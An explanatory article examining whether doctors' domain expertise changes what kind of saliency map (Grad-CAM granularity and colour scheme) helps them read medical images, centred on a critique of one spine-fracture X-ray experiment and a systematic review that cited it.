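# Does domain expertise change what kind of saliency explanation people need?

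## What is a saliency map, and who counts as an expert?

A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most influenced an AI model's output. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, a field whose researchers try to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who work with them. These people include radiologists, surgeons and other doctors who read medical images. Such doctors differ considerably in domain expertise, meaning knowledge and skill in the task itself, and it is an open question whether that difference changes what kind of map they need.

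Suppose two doctors open the same X-ray of a spine. One has read such films for twenty years and the other finished training last spring. A program displays the word "fracture", a probability of 87%, and a saliency map, which is a translucent patch of colour over the lower back, red in the middle and fading to blue. The older doctor may have already spotted the suspicious vertebra and may want to know whether the red covers its collapsed edge or only the general area. The younger doctor may find it helpful just to see the general area. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of user studies, Müller (2024) suggested something like this based on a single experiment. The idea is plausible, but testing it takes some care because "expert" and "need" each have several meanings that don't always coincide in practice.

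The program in the example is an image classifier, which takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a number for each label it has learned. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied a classifier without a saliency map. For each chest X-ray, the classifier gave radiologists only a probability for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. A radiologist who saw "70%" beside a finding could not tell from the screen which part of the X-ray had produced that number.

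A saliency map shows which parts of an image contributed to a model's prediction. In the terms that Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) use for clinical systems in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, it is a post hoc (computed after the model is trained), local (about a single prediction) and visual explanation. The most common method is Grad-CAM, which builds the map from the activations and gradients of one layer of the neural network. Müller found it in 57.4% of the reviewed studies. Most designers draw the result as a heatmap, a colour gradient over or beside the image, though some use outlines, blurring or cut-out segments.

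A saliency map shows only where the model found its evidence, not what it found there. A red patch over a vertebra could equally mean that the model picked up a broken edge, a harmless shadow, or a surgical screw that often appeared alongside fractures in the training images. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that heatmaps may highlight regions that correlate with a label without being valid evidence of disease, and that they can shift depending on how software prepares the image.

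How much this matters depends on the task. Müller describes an experiment in which laypeople guessed the exact age of faces and did no better with saliency maps. Presumably they could already see the wrinkles, and the hard part was estimating an age from them. In another experiment, experienced chess players chose better moves with one type of map and worse moves with two others. Finding where to look on the board was a large part of that task.

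### Expertise

Researchers who compare experts with novices tend to classify people by whatever information is easy to collect. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) observed in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that researchers in that field usually use job title, level of training and years in practice, and seldom an objective measure of how well someone reads images. The word "expertise" is used for at least four things: specialty, years of practice, measured skill, and knowledge of AI.

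Whether a radiologist counts as a specialist depends on the case, since someone who specialises in brains may have little specialist knowledge of knees. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* therefore scored 66 subspecialised radiologists only on cases from their own areas, and 57 general radiologists on all 20 cases. Perceptual skill also seems to be narrow. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists did about as well as laypeople at searching the crowded pictures in the *Where's Waldo* children's books. They also argue that searching a flat X-ray and scrolling through a stack of CT slices are different perceptual tasks, so someone who does well at one may not do well at the other.

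Years of practice are a weak guide to skill, at least among people who are already qualified. In *Interobserver variation in the interpretation of magnetic resonance enterography in Crohn's disease*, 20 specialist radiologists judged from bowel scans whether disease was present. The 16 classed as experienced, with a cut-off at five years, agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of their readings, and the four less experienced ones in 85%. Four people and 52 readings are far too few to show that the less experienced radiologists were better, but the experienced ones had no visible advantage. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* similarly found that, among 21 routine readers, years of reading mammograms had no influence on sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy, although readers over 45 raised fewer false alarms.

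A small study from November 2026 has specialty, years and skill side by side. Harrison, Beekman and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes*, asked four doctors to judge from X-rays whether 34 patients had a bone infection in the foot, and checked the answers against biopsies. They scored each doctor by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random infected case above a random uninfected one; 0.5 is guessing. On the first X-ray the scores were:

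| Reader | Years of experience | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 30 | 0.511 |
| Radiologist | 7 | 0.656 |
| Non-radiologist physician | 18 | 0.495 |
| Non-radiologist physician | 7 | 0.394 |

The radiologists did better than the other physicians, but the more senior reader did better in one pair and worse in the other. On a follow-up X-ray, typically taken about five weeks later, all four scored between 0.62 and 0.65, so the radiologists' advantage had nearly disappeared too. Only seven of the 34 patients were free of infection, so these scores are noisy. Still, a researcher who had labelled the radiologist with 30 years' experience "the expert" would have chosen someone whose score on the first X-ray was close to chance.

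The obvious remedy is to measure skill directly, but this can mislead, as Yu and colleagues showed with their own data. They studied whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI help. A radiologist who has bad luck on some unaided cases will look weak, and will then probably do better on those same cases with the AI because the bad luck doesn't repeat. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, they found a strong but spurious link between the two. When they used separate cases for each, the link was no longer statistically significant. Any claim that low-skilled readers benefit most from some kind of assistance has to hold up when skill and benefit are measured on separate cases.

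The same study recorded stand-ins for all four kinds of expertise: years of practice, subspecialty in chest imaging, unaided accuracy, and whether the radiologist had used AI tools before. The 140 radiologists varied widely in how much the AI helped or hurt them, and none of the four measures reliably predicted who would benefit. The system displayed probabilities without a saliency map, so this is evidence about AI advice in general. Still, it weakens the assumption that a doctor's seniority determines what kind of help will work.

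Having used an AI tool is also a weak proxy for AI expertise, which means knowing how machine-learning models work and fail. That knowledge would lead a doctor to wonder about the surgical screw. Younger workers don't necessarily have more of it. *Bridging the AI-Literacy Gap in Health Care* surveyed health workers in Flanders and found that those aged 40 to 50 reported the most knowledge of AI and those over 60 the least, while the under-40s were less familiar with it than the researchers had expected. The workers rated themselves, so the results may partly reflect confidence. Still, the twenty-year veteran with the spine X-ray could easily be a specialist of middling measured accuracy who knows more about classifiers than the newcomer does.

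### Need

A doctor might "need" a certain map because she prefers it, because she diagnoses more accurately with it, or because it helps her reject the program's advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers have studied these three needs very unevenly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, a list that does not include resistance to bad advice.

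*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, May 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and groups the results by what the researchers measured. Of the 18 studies that asked clinicians to compare explanations, 14 found a clear preference. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that tested it.

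Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as positive on accuracy, but some of these studies compared doctors who had both the AI and its explanation with doctors who had neither. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, but a reader who relied on the tally alone would credit it to the explanation.

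Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians against overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. Clinicians can like a saliency map that does nothing to prevent overreliance, so a finding that experienced doctors "need" detailed maps means little unless we know which of the three outcomes the researchers measured.

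The task matters too. In an image-focused task, the person judges the image, as the two doctors do when they diagnose. In an AI-focused task, the person judges the model. An engineer, for example, might try to predict its output or check whether it has learned to recognise a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film. Müller found that saliency maps helped more often in AI-focused tasks, mostly when the model was wrong, because the map can show the fault, for example by marking the stamp in red. In image-focused tasks, the maps helped only when the model was right, because they could then direct people to the correct features.

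This is a problem for medicine, where protection matters most when the model is wrong. The two kinds of task are also harder to separate than their labels suggest. Müller acknowledges that the review classified two experiments differently although they had the same structure. The one that asked whether a word fit a piece of an image was classed as image-focused, and the one that asked whether people accepted a label for an image was classed as AI-focused. A doctor deciding whether to believe the model is partly doing both.

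### The record up to February 2024, and since

Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and found 68 user studies of saliency maps that measured people's performance. Of these, 47 included a baseline in which people worked without any explanation. Among the 47, 55.3% reported at least one benefit, 70.2% at least one null effect, and 29.8% at least one case in which the map made people perform worse. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes. They count a large gain the same as a marginal one, and Müller warns against reading much into them. The review did not filter studies for quality, and barely half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of their performance data.

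Of the 68 studies, at least 61.8% used laypeople, mostly recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Six studies (8.8%) included domain experts, and 5.9% included AI experts. Gambetti and colleagues argue that in medicine, only tests with real clinicians on real tasks are a sound basis for judging an explanation. By that standard, most of these studies are not a sound basis for judging explanations in medicine. When domain experts classified images from their own work (medical scans or sonar images of mines), the maps usually did not improve on the baseline. Only one of the 68 studies examined whether domain expertise changes the effect of a map.

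More evidence has been published since then, but it hasn't changed much on this point. In the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), Müller still judged the evidence on human factors to be limited. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled results from classification tasks and found that people performed better with explainable AI support, but the analysis covers all types of explanation, so it can't settle the question for saliency maps.

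A more relevant review is by Ud Din and colleagues, who searched for studies up to November 2025. Of the 51 studies they included, 37 used saliency maps or similar methods, and 23 appeared in 2025. They concluded that such explanations often improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system but rarely improve diagnosis in the better-controlled studies. Thirty-three of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias. They noted participants' years of clinical experience where they could, but grouped their findings by type of explanation, so the evidence comparing more and less expert readers still comes from individual experiments.

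## What makes one map more detailed or differently coloured than another?

Müller's suggestion rests on an experiment that Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evidence-based XAI*. They gave spine surgeons and radiologists X-rays with Grad-CAM maps, varying the maps' colours and the neural network layer used to compute them. The layer determines the map's granularity, meaning how finely it divides the image.

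### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers called activations. Each activation measures how strongly one learned pattern is present in one part of the image. One feature map might have high values where bone has a broken edge, and another where bone is smooth, though real feature maps rarely have such clear meanings. Later layers combine the patterns from earlier ones, and the end of the network turns them into a score for each class, such as "fracture".

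Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used these activations to work out which parts of the image supported a given class. The method starts with a class *c* and a layer. For every cell (*i*, *j*) of every feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* in that layer, the software computes the gradient of the class score *y<sup>c</sup>*, which is how fast the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

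$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(i,j)}$$

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell, and sets any negative totals to zero. This last operation is called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result is a grid of the same size as the feature maps, which the software enlarges to fit the image.

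Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each two cells wide and two cells high. Map 1 responds to broken edges and map 2 to smooth bone. With some invented activations and gradients for the class "fracture", the calculation looks like this:

| Cell | Map 1 activation | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 activation | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
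| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2, so broken edges count towards a fracture and smooth bone counts against one. The top right cell, for example, gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

Before drawing the map, software usually divides every value by the largest one, which here gives 1 for the top left cell and 0.4 for the top right. It then enlarges the grid by interpolation, filling the space between cell centres with intermediate values. A pixel halfway between the centres of the two top cells gets 0.7. The resulting map looks smooth and detailed to the doctor, but it is computed from only four numbers.

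The division also means that full red marks the most influential part of this image, however strong the evidence was. If all four values had been ten times smaller, the picture would look the same. A doctor therefore can't compare the red on one X-ray with the red on another.

Setting negative values to zero makes maps better at locating objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left this step out, the localisation error on a standard set of photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The step also makes the two bottom cells look irrelevant, although smooth bone there counted against a fracture. An ordinary Grad-CAM map leaves out the regions that count against a class, but Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that marks them by reversing the sign of the gradients.

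The averaging step can also highlight cells where a stronger activation would not have raised the fracture score. In the top right cell, the gradient is zero for map 1 and negative for map 2, yet the cell still gets 40% of the maximum. Map 1's weight comes from its gradient in the top left cell, but the formula applies that weight everywhere. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging assumes a feature is equally relevant across the whole image, which is doubtful when the target is a small lesion. A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding. In the toy example, that would leave only the top left cell with a positive value.

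### How the layer sets the granularity

Famiglini and colleagues used a network called ResNeXt-50, which processes images in four successive blocks. After the first, each block halves the width and height of the grid. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the paper that introduced this design, gives the grid sizes. The last column below assumes a standard input image 224 pixels wide and uses the 800-pixel display from the experiment:

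| Block | Grid | Number of cells | Width of one cell on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 14 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 29 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 57 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 114 pixels |

The finer maps in the experiment came from the third block and the coarser ones from the fourth. Suppose the collapsed edge of a vertebra takes up a square 60 pixels wide on the screen. It would fill about one cell of the third block's grid, but only about a quarter of a cell in the fourth's. A map from the fourth block could colour the right cell red, but it couldn't show which quarter of the cell mattered.

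Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, adding a finer layer when the target fills fewer than about four cells. On the 800-pixel display, four cells make a square about 114 pixels wide in the third block and 229 pixels wide in the fourth, so the collapsed edge would count as small even for the finer map. They tested the idea by counting how often the brightest point of a map fell on the target. Adding finer layers raised this hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. The hit rate measures agreement with outlines that people drew, and a model may base its prediction on something outside the outline.

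Designers nearly always use the last convolutional layer, even though earlier layers have finer grids, which are better for small targets. This is because early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which occur all over an image and in images of every class. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, and found that maps became progressively worse at earlier layers. In residual networks, a family that includes ResNeXt, maps from the last block highlighted the cat or dog in a photograph, but maps from earlier blocks did not. They saw the same trend in a 50-layer version, which has the same sequence of grid sizes as ResNeXt-50.

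Maps at the far end of this trade-off have a value for every pixel. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each input pixel. Such maps have the same resolution as the image, but they tend to be noisy.

The trade-off remains ten years after the original paper. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note that maps from deep layers must be enlarged so much that the process introduces artefacts and hides fine detail, while maps from shallow layers are sharper but noisier and less specific to the class. They argue that the right level of detail depends on the task. A dermatologist checking whether a mole has an irregular border learns little from a patch of colour that covers the whole mole.

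Some newer methods try to get both. Domeniconi and colleagues use maps from deep layers to clean up maps from shallow ones. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) combines the maps from all convolutional layers and lets the user adjust how strongly it limits extreme values. Famiglini and colleagues ran ordinary Grad-CAM on one block at a time, so the maps shown to the doctors in their study still had the trade-off.

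### Why a finer map is not just a sharper one

The two maps in the experiment differed in the evidence they showed, not just in resolution. Famiglini and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and retrained only the fourth block and the final classification layer on spinal X-rays. The feature maps in the third block therefore still represent patterns learned from photographs. What the network learned about fractures affects a third-block map only through the weights, which are calculated from gradients that pass back through the retrained fourth block.

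Averaging the gradient also affects the two blocks differently. ResNeXt-50 itself averages each feature map from the fourth block before computing the class scores, so the gradient is the same in every cell of that map and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In the third block, the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging loses that variation. The third block's map is therefore finer but more prone to the error in the toy example, where a cell lit up because of evidence elsewhere.

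The two maps can mark different parts of the body. One X-ray showed a Chance fracture, a rare type in which the break runs from the front of the vertebra through to the back. The finer map marked an abnormal bend at the front of the vertebra, a useful clue. The coarser map mainly marked the spinous process, a bony projection at the back that this kind of fracture doesn't involve. Neither marked the fracture line through the pedicles, the short struts of bone that connect the front and back of the vertebra. One of the researchers chose this case because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often the finer map was better. But if doctors do better with finer maps, the reason could be that the colour was in a more useful place, and the size of the cells could have mattered little.

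### What the colours mean

The grid contains only numbers, so a designer has to decide how to colour them. Traditional colouring uses a gradient from blue for low importance to red for high importance, whatever class the model predicts. In semantic colouring, the hue shows the predicted class and the saturation shows importance. Famiglini and colleagues used red for a predicted fracture and blue for no fracture. A physician in one of their earlier studies had suggested the idea, because a traditional map doesn't show at a glance which class the model has predicted.

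The same colour can therefore mean different things. Suppose the model predicts that there is no fracture, and the front edge of a vertebra influenced that prediction most. A traditional map colours the edge red, which a hurried doctor might take as a warning. A semantic map colours it deep blue, which a doctor used to traditional maps might take to mean that the edge didn't matter. A doctor's past experience with heatmaps probably affects which mistake is more likely.

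A traditional map also needs a caption, because the map itself doesn't show the model's answer. In the experiment, doctors who saw traditional colours got the answer as text, while those who saw semantic colours had to read it from the hue. If one group made better diagnoses, it would therefore be hard to know whether the colours or the text was responsible.

Granularity and colouring are separate choices. The software sets the granularity when it computes the grid and the colours when it draws it, so any grid can have any colours. Famiglini and colleagues made four maps for each X-ray, combining fine and coarse grids with traditional and semantic colours. In Müller's summary, experienced doctors did better with finer maps and less experienced doctors did better with traditional colours. A single map can have both features, so these results don't show that the two groups need different maps.

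### How people read different designs

Most evidence on how people read these designs comes from non-specialists looking at everyday photographs. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked 43 online workers which of the two a map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which produces fine, edge-like maps, and 61% of the time when the researchers multiplied those maps by Grad-CAM's coarse ones. The fine maps were detailed, but much of the detail was the same whichever object they were supposed to explain.

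Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods in a task closer to how engineers use them. Their analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw maps from only one method:

- Grad-CAM, which produces broad patches in warm and cold colours.
- Guided Backpropagation, which mostly picks out the edges of important features.
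- LIME, which changes parts of the image, records how the output changes, and then cuts out the sections that mattered.

The task was AI-focused because participants judged the classifier's performance. For each of 12 classes, they studied three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that class. They then looked at six more photographs and predicted which ones it would get right.

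The researchers predicted in their preregistration (a public plan filed before collecting data) that people would do best with Guided Backpropagation, on the theory that human vision prefers edges to surfaces, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Those who used it misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Their predictions were also wrong about 37% of the time, compared with 39% for Guided Backpropagation and 40% for LIME, though only the difference from LIME was statistically significant. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures of map quality, so those measures were a poor guide to which map would help people most.

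These differences are small. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that finer maps are always better, but it can't isolate the effect of granularity because the three methods also differ in algorithm and colours.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, avoided that problem by using Grad-CAM throughout and changing only the display. They divided 90 laypeople into three groups, who saw either heatmaps, contour lines like those on a hiking map, or binary masks, which show or hide each part of the image. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of a map with different display settings and selected all those that captured an outlined object well.

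People accepted more of the heatmaps and contours as the overlap between the map and the object increased, but the increase was much smaller for masks. They seem to have used the levels of importance to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask doesn't allow. Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly, although people reported that contours took more mental effort. A few visible levels may therefore be enough, without a continuous range of colour. But the heatmaps ran from dark red to bright yellow, so the study can't show whether traditional or semantic colouring is better.

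Zhao and colleagues also found that people were more forgiving of maps that were too big. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, and 2.4 when it covered too little. If doctors react in the same way, a coarse map could seem right because the fracture is somewhere inside the patch. But the participants were only judging whether the map fitted an object they could already see, whereas a doctor looking for a subtle fracture doesn't have an outline to check against.

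"Granularity" also has another, easily confused meaning in this field. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues use it for how specific the user's question is. "Why is this a husky?" is a fine-grained question and "Why is this a dog?" is a coarse one. They separately distinguish questions about a single class from contrastive questions, such as "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" A map that highlights fur texture might be a good answer to why the animal is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. Users who aren't told which question the map answers may well guess wrong.

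Elisha and colleagues developed their scheme to evaluate saliency methods, and they tested it by hiding parts of images and measuring how the model's probabilities changed. This doesn't establish which questions experts or novices ask, but it does highlight a limit that choosing a different layer can't remove. The model in the spine experiment had only two classes, fracture and no fracture. A surgeon couldn't have used it to find out why an injury looked like a Chance fracture and not a more common type, even with a map that had a separate value for every pixel.

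## What happened when spine surgeons and radiologists used different maps?

Famiglini and colleagues compared fine maps with coarse ones, and traditional colours with semantic ones. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists who specialise in bones and muscles each used an AI model to help them check the same 18 X-rays for fractures of the thoracolumbar spine, which runs through the chest and lower back.

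### The experiment

The X-rays came from 151 injured patients at a Milan hospital. The researchers cropped them into 630 pictures of one or more vertebrae, 302 of which contained a fracture. Three experienced spine surgeons labelled the pictures with the help of CT and MRI scans, so the labels didn't depend on the X-rays alone. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the pictures. Two spine surgeons then picked 18 test pictures not used in training, aiming for readable images of medium to high difficulty and a balance of fractures and healthy bone.

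The model probably made a fair number of mistakes. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) used the same 630 pictures and the same type of network. Its classifier got about 92% of the training pictures right but only 77% of the test pictures. At the test rate, the model would get about four of the 18 X-rays wrong, though the surgeons didn't choose the 18 at random.

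The doctors completed an online questionnaire. For each case, they saw the model's prediction alongside the X-ray and its map, with a slider for sweeping one image across the other. They then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the map, each on a four-point scale.

Everyone saw a map in every case, so the experiment can show which map was better but not whether any map was better than none. Some of the same researchers had studied AI support for this task in *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) and concluded that it clearly improved diagnosis. Müller left that study out of the review because its design did not separate the benefit of the maps from the benefit of the AI itself.

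One group of doctors saw only semantic colours and the other saw only traditional ones. Every doctor saw fine maps for the same nine X-rays and coarse maps for the other nine, so no X-ray appeared with both fine and coarse maps. To check whether one set of X-rays was easier, the researchers compared the doctors' difficulty ratings and found no significant difference between the sets (p = .175).

They also divided the doctors by experience, with a cut-off at five years of work in the field. The paper calls the less experienced group "novice and less expert physicians", but they were all practising spine surgeons or musculoskeletal radiologists.

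### Results by experience

The researchers calculated each doctor's accuracy under each condition and compared the averages. They reported the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the spread of scores among the doctors. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Some of the 18 comparisons could look significant by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards and counted adjusted values below .05 as significant.

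| Comparison | Experience | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Cohen's d | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine minus coarse | 5 years or more | +6.9 | 0.861 | .037 |
| Fine minus coarse | Under 5 years | +1.3 | 0.102 | .672 |
| Traditional minus semantic | 5 years or more | +4.1 | 0.66 | .176 |
| Traditional minus semantic | Under 5 years | +9.7 | 1.2 | .004 |

Experienced doctors were significantly more accurate with fine maps, and less experienced doctors with traditional colours. The other two differences went in the same direction but were not significant. Traditional colouring scored higher in both experience groups.

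These effects are modest when counted in X-rays. Each doctor saw nine X-rays with fine maps, so a gain of 6.9 points means about 0.6 more correct diagnoses per experienced doctor. Less experienced doctors with traditional colours got 1.7 more of the full 18 X-rays right, on average, than those with semantic colours. The gap for experienced doctors was 0.7.

### Results by verdict and difficulty

The researchers also compared the maps across all doctors, and then separately by the AI's verdict and by how difficult the doctors found the cases:

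| X-rays | Fine minus coarse (points) | Adjusted p | Traditional minus semantic (points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +4.1 | .044 | +4.9 | .001 |
| AI predicted a fracture | +13.4 | .001 | +5.5 | .027 |
| AI predicted no fracture | −5.9 | .073 | +8.4 | .009 |
| Lower difficulty | +7.0 | .004 | +4.0 | .073 |
| Higher difficulty | −1.9 | .672 | +10.3 | .010 |

Traditional colours did better in every row. The results for granularity depended much more on the case. When the AI predicted a fracture, fine maps did better than coarse ones by 13.4 points, the largest difference in the study. When it predicted no fracture, coarse maps did better, though not significantly. This is possibly because a fracture is in a particular place, which a fine map can show precisely, whereas the evidence that a spine is healthy is spread all over it.

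The value of a fine map thus depended more on the AI's verdict than on the doctor's experience. The gap between the two verdicts was 19.3 points, compared with 5.6 between the two experience groups. The researchers say a future system could consider the model's prediction and the difficulty of the case, along with expertise, when choosing a map.

Fine maps and traditional colours also worked well together. Fine maps had a significant advantage of 5.5 points among doctors who saw traditional colours, but only 2.7 points, which was not significant, among those who saw semantic ones. Traditional colours were ahead by 8.3 points on the X-rays with fine maps and by 5.6 points on those with coarse maps. (The overall figure of 4.9 ought to lie between these two, since everyone saw nine X-rays of each kind, but the paper doesn't explain why it is lower than both.)

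### Why finer maps might have helped

Famiglini and colleagues think the finer maps helped because they marked specific anatomical landmarks, and they illustrate this with two X-rays. One shows the Chance fracture described earlier, a type that makes up only 1–2% of thoracolumbar fractures. Neither map showed the whole break, but the finer one drew a doctor's eye to the bend at the front of the vertebra, which the researchers argue could be enough.

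The other is an A3 fracture, a much more common type that made up 26% of the cases in the dataset. In this patient the vertebra had barely changed shape, so the fracture was hard to see. The finer map marked the correct landmark, while the coarser one marked a slightly wider area too high up, over the disc between two vertebrae.

These examples show how the maps differed, but not how doctors used them. The researchers don't report how many doctors diagnosed either X-ray correctly, and each doctor saw only one of the two maps for each X-ray. The results by difficulty also don't fit well with the explanation that finer maps helped by pinpointing subtle damage. If that were the reason, the maps should have helped most with hard cases like the A3 fracture, but the gain came from the X-rays that doctors found easier.

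To test whether the maps highlighted the fracture, Pe and colleagues asked four radiologists, two of them still in training, to mark it on 27 of the test pictures. They combined the four sets of marks into one outline per picture and measured how well maps from the third and fourth blocks matched it. On average, the coarse maps covered 26.8% of the outlined area and the fine maps 4.7%. Coarse maps naturally cover more because their patches are bigger, but they also scored higher on a measure that penalises colour outside the outline (7.3% against 3.8%). The fine maps tended to highlight many small regions across the picture.

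This comparison has two weaknesses. Pe and colleagues used HiResCAM, whose fine maps can differ from those that Grad-CAM produces. The radiologists barely agreed about where the fractures were, scoring 0.025 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their outlines are an unreliable standard. Still, the results don't support the idea that the finer maps usually marked the right spot, and the two X-rays may be favourable examples.

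The researchers also suggest that experienced doctors gained more because detailed landmarks may match the way they already think about a fracture. Less experienced doctors may be unsure what the correct pattern looks like, in which case a broad patch is as useful to them as a precise mark.

They later suggest a different explanation. The model may have picked up signs that people don't normally look for, such as the effects of stiff muscles or tiny injuries around the break, and doctors should learn to recognise them. On the first explanation, a fine map helps experienced doctors by confirming what they know, and on the second, by showing them something new. The results are compatible with both, because the experiment recorded diagnoses and ratings but not what the doctors looked at or how they reasoned.

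### Why familiar colours might have helped

The doctors who had recommended semantic colours expected them to be more intuitive and to cause fewer misunderstandings about the AI's verdict. Famiglini and colleagues found the opposite, which they attribute to familiarity. Doctors had already seen red-blue heatmaps in other diagnostic tools, and according to Jakob's law, a rule of thumb in interface design, people do better with designs that work like the ones they know. The researchers add that experienced doctors may read the maps better whatever the colours, which would explain why colouring made less difference to them.

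Familiarity with heatmaps is a plausible explanation, but the questionnaire didn't ask the doctors about it. If it is the reason, the relevant experience is with heatmaps rather than spines, and a surgeon three years into the job could easily have more of it than a colleague with twenty years' practice. Brief training with semantic colours might also remove much of the difference.

### Confidence and usefulness

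Doctors rated the maps as more useful when the AI was right than when it was wrong, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that something about the wrong cases put them off. But the researchers didn't report the doctors' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong verdicts, so it isn't clear whether either kind of map kept doctors from relying too much on the AI.

The group with traditional colours tended to rate fine maps as more useful, while the group with semantic colours tended to rate coarse ones higher. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

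Doctors were somewhat more confident in their diagnoses when they had fine maps, but the difference was clear only in the group with semantic colours, where fine maps did not significantly improve accuracy. In the group with traditional colours, fine maps significantly improved accuracy but did not clearly raise confidence. A designer who chose maps by how confident they made doctors feel could therefore choose the wrong ones. The researchers didn't break down confidence or usefulness by years of practice, so the study doesn't show which maps experienced doctors preferred.

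### How the results became a claim about expertise

In the review, Müller summarised the four rows on experience by saying that granularity mattered for radiologists with more expertise and colouring mattered for those with less. Müller concluded from this that, depending on their expertise, "people may have different information requirements and thus need different visualisations".

The two statements count each significant result as an effect and each non-significant one as no effect. Elsewhere, the review states that each feature had an effect in only one group. But experienced doctors also scored higher with traditional colours, and Famiglini and colleagues describe that difference as moderately large. Their abstract reports that traditional maps "consistently yielded higher diagnostic accuracy across all groups", a finding that Müller's section on expertise omits. Neither paper tests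 whether the two experience groups differed significantly from each other.

The conclusion that people need different visualisations is even less well supported. All four rows favour a fine grid and traditional colours, so a hospital that took the results at face value would give every doctor the same map. At most, the rows suggest that experienced doctors would lose more from a coarse grid and less experienced doctors from unfamiliar colours.

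Müller's own view of the wider evidence also casts doubt on the claim. Müller judges that how saliency maps are drawn has only a small effect on performance, and mentions another study in which people did equally well with heatmaps and with blurring. If the drawing matters little, it is hard to see why different people would need different versions.

Müller did write "may", but people repeating the claim could easily drop that hedge, especially because the claim comes from a systematic review. Famiglini and colleagues rank evidence for design choices on a ten-level scale, with expert opinion at the bottom and systematic reviews of experiments with real practitioners at the top. They place their own study at the fourth or fifth level from the top. The claim about expertise still rests on that one study, so including it in a review doesn't raise its rank.

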